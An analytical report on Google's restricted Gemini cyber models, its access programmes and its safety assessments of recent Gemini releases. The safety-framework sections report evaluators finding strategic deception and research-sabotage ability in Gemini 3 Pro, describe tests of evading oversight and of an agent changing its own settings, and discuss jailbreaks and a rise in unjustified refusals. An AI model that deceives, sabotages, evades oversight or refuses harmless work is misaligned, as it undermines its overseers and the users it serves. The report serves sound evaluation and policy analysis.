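Google reserved Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners, who could not yet use it in July. Six weeks later, Google released a successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, through a new access program with more than 650 members. Journalists called 3.5 Flash Cyber a rival to Mythos, which Anthropic gives to selected security teams. The two models do similar work, but Google published no independent test comparing them.

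### The July pilot and the CodeMender preview

Popa and Flynn announced a limited pilot in which outside organizations would use Flash Cyber only through CodeMender. They said it would open "soon" and expand over time. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel wrote that only "a small set" of governments and partners would take part. According to TechRepublic, Google did not publish its selection criteria or offer a standalone API for the model.

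On the same day, Google opened a preview of CodeMender with its ordinary models. Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* covers both offers. TechRepublic reports that selected business customers could join the preview, but only to test and evaluate CodeMender, not for commercial or production work. In August, Google Cloud listed Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash as the models available for CodeMender. Preview customers got CodeMender's scans, test attacks and patches, but not Flash Cyber, the model Google had trained for security work.

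Google restricted Flash Cyber because it can help attackers as well as defenders. For example, the attack the model wrote against one of Google's own services got past two standard defenses. One places parts of a program at unpredictable memory addresses, and the other stops a program from executing memory it can also write to. Popa and Flynn argue that early access lets defenders fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

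### How Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their models

Anthropic offers Claude Mythos Preview to trusted security teams through Project Glasswing. In June it was extending the program beyond its first members, according to The Adversarial Podcast's *AI Executive Order, Project Glasswing Expanding, Cybersecurity Workforce* (2026). Quartz (2026) cites a CNBC report that Mythos had made Anthropic an early leader in automated code defense.

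OpenAI has a larger program, Trusted Access for Cyber, with several levels of access. OpenAI started it in February and expanded it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026). Individuals who pass an automated identity check can get ordinary models that refuse fewer security requests. Users willing to undergo further checks could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to analyze compiled software without its source code.

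In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduced the version that was current when Google announced Flash Cyber. SecurityBrief UK reports that individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on stronger account protection, while organizations could instead confirm that their logins resisted phishing. OpenAI still blocked requests that could support real attacks.

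Three weeks after Google's announcement, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and two tiers of access. UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* describes Daybreak Blue as the entry point for most security teams, giving them general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, for work such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for approved partners who do riskier work, such as breaking into a client's systems to test them.

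| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted model | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Type of model | Small, with extra training on security | Large and general | Large and general, adapted to refuse less security work |
| What the company restricts | The whole model | The whole model | The more permissive version |
| Who qualifies | Governments and trusted partners | Trusted security teams in Project Glasswing | Approved organizations in Daybreak Red |

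OpenAI sometimes holds back a whole model too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that, days before the August launch, OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, because it had shown critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

The sizes in the table come from Google's own description. Popa and Flynn call Flash Cyber "lightweight" and the competing models significantly larger, but give no figures.

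With no price available for Flash Cyber, the prices of ordinary models allow only a rough comparison. Cyber Security News lists GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Gemini 3.5 Flash costs 30% as much for both. If Flash Cyber cost the same as 3.5 Flash, and each call used as many tokens as a call to Sol, three calls would cost 10% less than one call to Sol. Five calls, the limit in Google's CyberGym test, would cost 50% more, so Flash Cyber would save money only if it used fewer tokens per call or needed fewer calls.

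### Was it a "Mythos rival"?

The label "Mythos rival" comes from the headline of a Next Web article, *Google launches Gemini 3.6 Flash and a Mythos rival* (Constantin, 2026), which described Flash Cyber as "aimed straight at Anthropic". CNBC also said the release could help Google catch up with Anthropic, according to Quartz.

The label fairly describes what Google was trying to do. Both companies offered trusted organizations a model that finds serious flaws in software, and Google compared its model with Mythos in its CyberGym chart.

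It is less convincing as a claim about ability, because the CyberGym comparison favored Google's model, the Chrome tests did not include Mythos, and Google published no score for exploiting flaws.

Google also differed from Anthropic in relying on many cheap searches by a small model rather than on a large general one. The large model may be better at finding flaws that depend on how several distant parts of a program interact.

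A fair test would give both models the same harness, the same budget and a set of undisclosed flaws. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel said CodeMender would support other companies' models later in the year, which would make such a test easier. In November, Google Cloud still listed only Gemini models as options.

### Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and the Fairwind Program

Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber on 2 September, together with the Fairwind Program, which controls access to it. Google now specified the kinds of organization it wanted in the program. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) lists governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power networks, and companies whose software many others depend on. According to SiliconANGLE, early members included Snowflake, CrowdStrike and Datadog.

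Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the conditions:

- Google checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct.
- Members may give access only to their own cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams. (Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission.)
- Each user needs an individual login with phishing-resistant authentication, and the member must keep track of who uses the model.
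- Members may use the model for dual-use work such as simulated attacks and malware analysis, but only for defense or academic research.
- Members may not share or resell access.

Researchers and organizations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google directs those who aren't customers yet to its instructions for joining. This makes Fairwind harder for an independent researcher to enter than OpenAI's program, which verifies individuals as well as organizations.

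Flash Cyber scored 86.2% on CyberGym, 2.4 points above Mythos 5. If Google ran all 1,507 tasks, that lead is about 36 tasks. If it used the 300-task subset, the lead is about seven tasks, which could easily be chance. And if CodeMender again called the model several times per answer, some of the lead is due to the harness. The score suggests that the two models perform similarly on this benchmark, but doesn't establish that Google's is better.

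Google reports that 3.8 Flash Cyber solved 47.2% of patching tasks in one attempt on CWE-Bench, which is run by an outside company, Collinear. An unnamed "leading frontier model" scored 47.8%, at a significantly higher cost according to Google. Both failed more than half the time, so Flynn's statement that defenders can get "deployment-ready patches in minutes" is true of some flaws at most.

Google's other evidence comes from its own teams. Chrome's security staff found that the model wrote 2.6 times as many correct patches as the best commercial models. Google-owned Wiz measured 7.5% to 9.7% higher recall (the share of real flaws found) on its penetration testing benchmark, at between a fifth and less than half the cost of other leading models. On an internal test in 20 programming languages, the model found more than 70% of the flaws. Google did not say whether any of these comparisons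 included Mythos.

The public and restricted models also became more alike. In July, only Flash Cyber had the extra security training. In September, Google said that 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber shared the same core, and that security training had improved both models' coding and reasoning. Google restricted the Cyber version because its safeguards for security work were looser. This is closer to OpenAI's approach, in which vetted users get a more permissive version of a general model.

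### Did the July pilot ever open?

There is no public sign that the pilot opened under the name Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. Google Cloud did not list the model in its CodeMender documentation in early August or in a copy from 6 September. By November, Google Cloud listed three cyber models for Fairwind members, none of them 3.5 Flash Cyber. Flynn's launch post doesn't mention 3.5 Flash Cyber, and Google's announcement of the new model uses it only as a comparison.

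The documentation doesn't settle the question, because the 6 September copy also omits 3.8 Flash Cyber, which Google had launched four days earlier. Google could have run a private pilot without listing the model. Fairwind also had more than 650 partners on its first day, so Google must have begun recruiting them before September, and some may have tried the older model. But Flynn mentions only partners using 3.8 Flash Cyber. Most likely, Google turned the planned pilot into Fairwind and replaced the older model when few or no outsiders had used it.

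### The Gemini 4 cyber models

Google soon added larger models to the program. On 30 September it gave Fairwind members Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, with its cyber safeguards removed. Nobody else outside Google could use Argon at first (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). Google said it was still strengthening the safeguards against misuse. It also said Argon had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*).

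Google opened Argon to everyone on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). At the end of the month it released Gemini 4 Carbon, again to vetted defenders first. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, another security benchmark.

In July, Google promoted Flash Cyber as an alternative to "large, costly cybersecurity models", but ten weeks later it was offering one of its own. It kept the small model too, and CodeMender now uses the two together. If the safeguards in the public version of Argon or Carbon block a request, CodeMender automatically sends it to 3.8 Flash Cyber, or to ordinary 3.8 Flash if the customer doesn't have access to Flash Cyber.

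### The dispute over restricted access

The head start Google promised can be short. Fairwind members had Argon for 13 days before the public did, and a bank or hospital may need longer than that to test a patch and install it on every machine. But members also have a version without the cyber safeguards, and they keep that advantage after the public release.

Critics object to letting companies decide who counts as a defender. In April, three months before Google announced Flash Cyber, OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred clear criteria and automated identity checks. OpenAI competes with Google and also reserves its most permissive models for organizations it has approved, so the two companies differ mainly in how they treat everyone else. Governments also influence these decisions. Cyber Security News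 reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the public release of GPT-5.6, and Google takes part in a voluntary US process for early access to new models.

iMagazine's Polish column *Google bawi się w Departament Stanu* (2026) ("Google plays at being the State Department") raises a different concern, governments' dependence on Google. It argues that countries are handing Big Tech the keys to their infrastructure because they have no alternative. Google has not answered the column, but its rules for CodeMender address part of the concern. Google Cloud says that Google doesn't train its models on customers' code and that no Google employee can read it. Google deletes session data within seven days. These rules protect a government's code, but the government still depends on a model that Google can change, withdraw or make more expensive.

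Restricted programs can also favor organizations that already have good security teams. Fairwind members need specialists to use the model and must monitor its use, which is difficult for a small water company or school district. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that American cybersecurity will improve only if government, companies and nonprofits work to make these tools widely and safely available. It supports trusted access programs, as long as defenders also have an effective way to prioritize and fix the flaws they find.

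Google and OpenAI have both promised help for smaller organizations. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical support, starting with American organizations such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. Much of this is access to OpenAI's own products rather than cash. Google points to $36 million in grants for 35 cybersecurity clinics, which have given free help to more than 1,250 hospitals, school districts and utilities. The clinics provide people to help, which small organizations may need more than a better model, but the grants don't include access to Flash Cyber.

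Google also responds that any of its cloud customers can run CodeMender with a public model. In the July test on Chrome's JavaScript engine, ordinary 3.5 Flash with its safeguards switched off found only eight fewer issues than Flash Cyber. The public model may refuse some of the same work for customers, and Axios reports that many defenders have run into frequent refusals from the leading models.

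Open models also weaken the case for restriction, because nobody can control who uses them once they are public. OpenAI argues in its cybersecurity action plan that criminals will use whatever tools are available, and that existing models are already useful for much of this work. Flynn replies that smaller open models may struggle to repair complex flaws, and that their users have to build their own tools. This explains why a defender might prefer Google's product, but an attacker doesn't need to repair anything. Google's argument for running many cheap searches also applies to attackers, since a criminal with an open model and a good harness can do the same.

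Restricting Flash Cyber could still slow attackers, since they would have to build that harness and do without Google's security training. How much time this gives defenders depends on how close the open models are to Flash Cyber, and Google has published no comparison. Flynn says Google will work with leaders of the open-model community on how to balance open access and security, but does not say where that balance should be.

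## How Google judged the models safe to release

Google cleared Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite mainly by comparing them with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it had tested for dangerous abilities in February. The comparison is convincing for Flash-Lite but weaker for 3.6 Flash, which is much better than 3.1 Pro at some of the work involved in AI research. Google does not appear to have published any safety assessment of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber.

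### The thresholds in Google's framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the company looks for model abilities that could cause severe harm. Version 3.1, dated 17 April, was in force when Google released the three models. Google defines one or more Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) for each type of risk. A model that reaches a CCL could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards.

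| Risk | What it takes to reach the CCL |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add harm on a severe scale |
| Cyberattacks | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add harm on a severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation | The model can systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, adding harm on a severe scale |
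| AI research: acceleration | Developers have used the model to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
| AI research: automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |

Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL and calls the margin between them a "safety buffer". A model that crosses the threshold may not be dangerous, but a later one could reach the CCL before Google's next full round of tests. If no model has crossed the threshold, Google assumes that models it develops before the next round will stay below the CCL.

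Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover significant but not severe harm. One concerns CBRN weapons, and the other concerns stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight) and situational awareness (the ability to discover and use details of the model's own setup). Google has to assess the remaining risk before it releases a model that reaches a TCL.

Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new model outside the company. A later version needs another full assessment only if it is materially more capable and the added capability could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk. Google counts two models as versions of the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run.

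### What Google found in Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model reached no critical capability level (CCL) and crossed the alert threshold only for cyberattacks. It gave highly accurate and usable information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not the complete, detailed instructions that an attacker would need at critical stages. In the manipulation tests, it raised the odds of changing someone's beliefs by a factor of up to 3.6 compared with material that did not come from AI, which was no higher than for Gemini 3 Pro.

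Google measures progress toward automated AI research with five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine learning problems that take human engineers several hours. A score of 1 matches a human-written solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human-written solution.

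These scores don't mean the model can replace a researcher. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the agent gets 16 attempts of two hours each, and on most tasks only its best result counts. The tasks also cover a narrow part of what AI researchers do.

Google has not published the alert threshold for RE-Bench, so outsiders can't tell how close 3.1 Pro came to it. The margin is probably smaller than it was for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored lower. Google described Gemini 3 Pro as "substantially below" the threshold in November 2025, but described 3.1 Pro only as "beneath" it in February 2026.

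### Why Google relied on the older assessment

In the July model cards for 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google makes the same argument it made for Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was Google's most generally capable model, did not reach any critical capability level (CCL) in the company's Frontier Safety Framework. Google says the two new models have no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" over 3.1 Pro in the framework's domains, so it considers them unlikely to reach a CCL either.

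This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating expensive tests, because if a stronger model can't do something dangerous, a weaker one probably can't either. Google also compares each new Flash model directly with 3.1 Pro instead of with the previous Flash, so a series of small improvements is less likely to go unnoticed. And it ran most of the February tests with Deep Think, a mode in which 3.1 Pro reasons for longer, so those tests give a stronger baseline than the ordinary Pro model would.

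The argument is strongest for Flash-Lite. In July, Google published results for Flash-Lite and 3.1 Pro on nine benchmarks. 3.1 Pro was ahead on seven, the two tied on one, and Flash-Lite was ahead only on office work.

It also works fairly well for 3.6 Flash and CBRN weapons, where scientific knowledge matters a great deal. The scores on Humanity's Last Exam don't suggest that 3.6 Flash has much more scientific knowledge than the Pro model.

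### Whether the coding gains matter

Possible gains in AI research ability are harder to dismiss. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 49% on DeepSWE and 63.9% on MLE-Bench, while 3.1 Pro scored 12% and 42.6%. MLE-Bench, like RE-Bench, tests machine learning engineering. DeepSWE tests ordinary programming, but AI researchers also spend a lot of time changing large programs.

Google promoted the MLE-Bench gain as progress in "ML Research", which is hard to reconcile with its statement in a model card for the same release that it found no material increase in any of the framework's domains.

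The model is still very unlikely to have reached either CCL for AI research. It fails about half of the DeepSWE tasks, and neither benchmark covers all of a research team's work. The acceleration CCL depends on how fast AI development is moving, which no benchmark can measure. The framework allows Google to judge this using information about its own progress.

Google's conclusion is therefore probably right, but the reason it gives is weak. A more convincing reason would have been that 3.6 Flash had improved at AI research but was still far from the CCL. Supporting that claim would have required a RE-Bench score, which Google did not publish for this model. The score would also show whether the model had crossed the alert threshold. If it had, Google could no longer rely on the safety buffer for its next models.

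The gains may matter for situational awareness too. In February, 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. In one, the agent can complete a long answer only if it notices that its settings limit its output and changes them. A better coding agent might well be better at this. But the threshold also requires stealth, and on the stealth challenges 3.1 Pro performed about as well as Gemini 3 Pro, which had solved one of four.

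### What the model cards leave out

Neither card mentions the TCLs, which Google introduced two months after it assessed 3.1 Pro. This makes little difference for stealth and situational awareness, because the previous version of the framework had a CCL with almost the same definition. But a model can be below the CCL for CBRN weapons and still reach the TCL, so the cards don't establish whether the new models reach it. Google had already found that 3.1 Pro's answers in this area were accurate and usable. It may have checked the new models against the TCL without publishing the result.

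The cards also don't name the tests behind the finding of no material increase, or report any testing by outside groups. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind reports that independent evaluators found a substantial tendency toward strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. They also found that the model was better than its predecessors at sabotaging AI research, though it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage. Google concluded that severe harm was very unlikely because the model lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness.

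### Extra testing for cyberattacks

Google assessed 3.6 Flash's cyberattack capabilities by comparing it with other models and running additional tests. It needed the tests because earlier Gemini 3 models had crossed the alert threshold, which left no safety buffer. Google found that 3.6 Flash remained below the critical capability level (CCL), but did not publish the scores or describe the tests.

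For example, the 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro describes 12 hard challenges that each tested a single skill, such as writing an attack for a known vulnerability, and 13 newer ones that simulated a complete attack. In these simulations, the agent might have to find a target, break in, explore the network and break into a second machine. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 single-skill challenges but none of the 13 simulations.

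A model can cross the alert threshold and still be below the CCL if it can do most of the steps of an attack but can't combine them. The most useful figure for 3.6 Flash, which is better at long tasks, would be the number of complete attacks it solved, but Google didn't give one. It gave no count for 3.1 Pro either, and said only that the model's cyber abilities had increased since Gemini 3 Pro.

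Google doesn't mention any extra cyber testing for Flash-Lite. It may have thought such testing unnecessary because the model is much weaker than 3.1 Pro at command-line work.

### Everyday content safety

Google also tests whether its models produce content that breaks its rules, and whether they refuse harmless requests. The table shows the change in percentage points from each model's predecessor (3.5 Flash for 3.6 Flash, and 3.1 Flash-Lite for 3.5 Flash-Lite). Negative numbers are improvements for violations and refusals, while positive numbers are improvements for tone, which measures how the model words its refusals.

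| Automated test | Better direction | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations in text | Lower | −1.35 | −8.14 |
| Violations across several languages | Lower | −5.45 | −0.92 |
| Violations in replies to images | Lower | 0 | 0 |
| Tone | Higher | −3.31 | +3.04 |
| Unjustified refusals | Lower | +0.25 | +5.32 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash broke the rules less often than before, especially in the multilingual test, and refused harmless requests about as often. Its refusals had a worse tone, but Google DeepMind says this does not affect the model's overall safety.

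Flash-Lite improved more on text, but its rate of unjustified refusals rose by 5.32 points, or about 53 more refusals for every 1,000 borderline requests. Google DeepMind calls this a "slight regression" and says the model is more likely to refuse on sensitive topics to stay safe. Some of the fall in violations may therefore come from refusing more often rather than from telling harmful and harmless requests apart more accurately. The extra refusals could be a nuisance for a company that uses Flash-Lite to sort medical questions or abusive comments, where many harmless requests look sensitive.

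Google publishes only the changes in violation rates, not the rates. A fall of 8.14 percentage points could mean that violations dropped from 10% to about 2%, or from 40% to about 32%, and a model at 2% would be far safer than one at 32%. Google also warns that it has revised the tests, so readers can't add up the changes from several model cards to follow the trend.

Specialists outside the development team also tried to provoke harmful replies, a practice called red teaming. Both models met Google's launch requirements for child safety, and the testers found no egregious problems outside the areas that Google's rules cover. Staff reviewed the violations that the automated tests flagged and judged nearly all of them false alarms or not egregious.

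### Resistance to jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, for example by presenting a request for a weapon recipe as part of a story. Google says stronger safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse make 3.6 Flash "substantially more resistant to jailbreaks". It also says it trained the model to refuse as few beneficial requests as possible.

Google gives no figures for this claim and cites no outside test. Useful evidence would include the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded against 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, with the same prompts and number of attempts for each. The content-safety table can't replace such a test, because ordinary rule-breaking requests are easier to refuse than prompts that an attacker has revised many times. Google lists jailbreak resistance under known limitations in the model card and says it is still working on it.

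According to the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google's safeguards can include filtering requests, training the model to follow safety rules, and using red teams to look for jailbreaks, including universal ones that work on many requests. The model should refuse to give concrete help with an attack but may explain what anyone could find in a textbook. In cybersecurity, it may analyze publicly known attacks and discuss how to write safer code. Google applied these safeguards to Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, even though the model had not reached any Critical Capability Level (CCL).

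### No published assessment of Flash Cyber

Google appears not to have published a model card for Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, and Popa and Flynn's announcement does not mention a CCL assessment. This is the most important omission in the release, because Google trained the model specifically for one of the domains in its framework.

Google's argument for the other two models would be hard to apply to Flash Cyber. Google found in May that 3.5 Flash was below the cyber CCL, but Flash Cyber is clearly better at finding serious vulnerabilities. That improvement and the attack it wrote on a Google service don't prove that it reached the CCL, but both are good reasons to test whether it did.

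Google may have tested the model privately, or it may not have needed to. Google DeepMind allows a release to a small number of trusted testers without a full assessment if the responsible internal body accepts the remaining risk. The framework's deployment safeguards against misuse apply only to releases outside the company, so Google's own use of the model doesn't trigger them. The framework also doesn't require Google to publish an assessment for every model.

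Restricted access reduces the number of people who could misuse Flash Cyber, and small, private releases count as less risky under the framework. But governments and companies deciding whether to run the model on their own code had no published account of how dangerous it would be if someone stole a user's login or an insider misused it.

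## The delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro and the start of Gemini 4

Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026 and appears never to have released it. Employees told reporters that the model was too weak at coding and that the versions Google tried improved too little on its cheaper Flash models. Google released two more Flash models in August and September, then moved on to Gemini 4. The first model of that generation, Gemini 4 Argon, became public on 13 October.

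### The missed June date

When Google announced the Gemini 3.5 series on 19 May, it released only 3.5 Flash. It said its own staff were already using 3.5 Pro and that it looked "forward to rolling it out next month", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues*. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, also gave June as the release date at the I/O conference. By the end of June, Google had neither released 3.5 Pro nor announced a new date.

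On 16 July, Bloomberg reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule while Google tried to improve it, particularly at coding. The report drew on ten current and former employees, according to Babu's summary for Reuters. Some engineers, researchers and managers were worried because OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models that outperformed Gemini. The public deadline had passed only about two weeks earlier, so "months" probably refers to an earlier internal target.

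Bloomberg also reported that Google had changed Gemini's training data in late June to improve its coding, but the results were disappointing. Search Engine Journal attributes this detail to only one of the employees. Li (2026) infers in *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* that Google had partly restarted development after the May conference. That seems likely, since a company about to release a finished model would have little reason to change its training data.

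Google responded that it was testing 3.5 Pro, "an upgraded Flash model" and other models with partners. The upgraded Flash was presumably Gemini 3.6 Flash, which came out five days later. In the 21 July announcement, Google again said that partners were testing 3.5 Pro and promised to launch it "as soon as it's ready" (9to5Google, *What Google has teased about Gemini 4*, 2026), but didn't commit to a date. A day later, Pichai (2026) said in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* only that the model was "currently in testing".

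Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, therefore remained Google's newest public Pro model. Customers who wanted a new Gemini model larger than Flash had to wait almost eight months.

### Reported causes and confirmed ones

Google has confirmed that Gemini was weak at coding, but only the employees linked this to the delay of 3.5 Pro. Pichai said in May that Google was "a bit behind" in agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming jobs over many steps. He connected this to Google's lack of a coding product like those that supply its competitors with data. Such a product can show which of a model's changes programmers keep, correct or throw away. On the July earnings call, Pichai again said Google needed to improve at coding. He was talking about Gemini in general.

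*Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google had given coding more researchers and computing power since the beginning of the year. The Information reported that by April Google had also formed a coding "strike team" that directly involved its cofounder Sergey Brin and Koray Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's technology chief. The effort may have started too late. A DeepMind employee who worked on training told Axios that Google had not made agentic coding a priority while it was defending its search business against ChatGPT.

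Li describes other obstacles that Bloomberg reported. Former employees said some engineers believed people should write all important code by hand. Others ran into limits on the computing capacity available for AI tools. DeepMind, Google Cloud and the Android team were also each developing their own coding tools for the public. These problems could have slowed Google's progress in coding, but their connection to 3.5 Pro is indirect. The resistance to AI-written code can't have been very widespread, because AI was already generating 75% of Google's new code in April.

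Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, citing conversations with half a dozen current and former DeepMind employees, reports that poor morale contributed to the delays, though its role is disputed. Some of the employees blamed an April agreement that lets the US military use Google's technology, while others described burnout from always being a step behind competitors. Noam Shazeer, a Gemini leader, had left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper had left for Anthropic.

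Google denied that low morale was hurting its models or that large numbers of employees were leaving over the military agreement. It told Axios that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job at Google accepted it.

Both accounts could be true, because an attrition rate counts every departure equally and can fall even as a company loses some of its most important researchers. But the departures haven't been shown to have caused the delay, since nobody has said publicly what work on 3.5 Pro stopped or slowed when these people left.

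Google also said in July that it was "productively engaged with the U.S. government". That could suggest another cause for the delay, because national security concerns had recently affected models from both of its main rivals. Babu notes that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 after requests from the government, and that Anthropic temporarily disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after an export control order in June. However, none of the reports on 3.5 Pro says that officials delayed it.

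### Why Google could release Flash but not Pro

Flash models need less computing power to modify than Pro, according to people cited by the Wall Street Journal, so several research teams can test different ideas on Flash at the same time.

Suppose training and testing one change takes five times as much computing on Pro as on Flash, and one change in five is useful. With the same chips, Google could test five changes to Flash, and expect one improvement, in the time it takes to test one change to Pro. The real ratio isn't public, but any large difference in computing would have a similar effect. A failed experiment on Flash also ties up fewer chips.

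Pro also had to meet a standard that rose with each new Flash release. Shao, again citing the Journal, reports that Google discarded internal candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough over Flash. A larger model costs more to run, so it has to be clearly better for customers to choose it. In July, 3.6 Flash was ahead of 3.1 Pro on every test in Google's comparison, so a new Pro model could have been much better than 3.1 Pro and still have given customers little reason to pay extra.

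Google also had a commercial reason to favor Flash. Pichai said the company's models were processing about 22 billion tokens per minute through its APIs, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier, and that Google was short of computing capacity. A smaller model generally lets the same chips serve more customers.

*Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), an article for the research company SemiAnalysis, blames Google for selling too much computing power to Gemini's competitors. The article estimates that Anthropic will directly buy more than 20% of the TPUs (Google's own AI chips) that ship between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027.

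Those sales can't explain why 3.5 Pro missed June, because they started afterward. But Google was already renting hundreds of thousands of TPUs to Anthropic, so its own researchers may have had fewer than they wanted. Pichai said on the earnings call, however, that the development of frontier models, the most capable ones, got priority for the chips. He did not say how many chips that work received, so outsiders can't tell whether the Gemini teams had enough.

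### What Google said about Gemini 4

In the July announcement, Google said it had begun its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", for Gemini 4. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Developers then train the resulting base model further to follow instructions, write code and use tools.

Pichai told analysts that the next generation of frontier models would need "much larger base models" and that Gemini 4 would be one. He did not give its size, the amount of computing it would use or a release date.

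Pichai's explanation also lowered expectations for 3.5 Pro. If Google needed a larger base model to compete at the frontier, 3.5 Pro was unlikely to be competitive there, even with better training data. He didn't say this directly, but when an analyst asked whether Gemini could remain among the leading models, he talked about 3.6 Flash and Gemini 4 rather than 3.5 Pro, which Google was still testing.

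On the same call, Pichai said Google planned to release models "almost at a monthly cadence". 9to5Google took this to mean new versions of Gemini 3.x Flash, while The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* applied it to future models in general. The Decoder's *Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger base models* said 3.5 Pro did not seem to be part of the schedule.

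Pichai's full answer mostly supports 9to5Google. He began with 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, promised "continued iterations of that model", and said the near-monthly releases would come "as we are building Gemini 4". He was describing what Google would release before Gemini 4 was ready, and his only examples were Flash models. He also said Gemini 4 would later become the basis for rapid releases, so it is easy to read the monthly schedule as a promise about Gemini 4 itself.

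Google kept to the schedule both before and after Gemini 4 arrived. The table covers its main general-purpose models and counts restricted releases.

| First release in 2026 | Model | Days since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Gemini 3.5 Flash | — |
| 21 July | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63 |
| 13 August | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 23 |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20 |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | 28 |
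| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | 21 |

### Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash

Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August with a half-price offer that also covered 3.6 Flash. Artificial Analysis gave the new model 56 on its Intelligence Index, compared with 52 for 3.6 Flash on the same version of the tests. Most of the gain came from agent work. The new model scored eight points higher on Terminal-Bench and 103 Elo points higher on GDPval-AA, a test of office work.

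It also beat much more expensive models on two newer tests. On AutomationBench-AA, in which agents work in simulated business software, it scored 62.7%, compared with 51.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On AA-AnalystAgent, which consists of complex questions about spreadsheets and documents, it scored 60%, compared with 54% for Claude Opus 5. A company that mainly wanted an agent for this kind of work might therefore have had little use for a larger Gemini.

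Google released 3.8 Flash less than three weeks later, together with its restricted Cyber version. Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports a score of 59. The model improved most on the bank customer service test, completing 45% of the tasks, 12 percentage points more than 3.7 Flash.

The cost per task rose from $0.40 to $0.58, even though Google charged the same price per token. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 30% more output tokens per task, about 48,000 on average, and took more turns. As with 3.5 Flash in May, Google got better results partly by having the model do more work.

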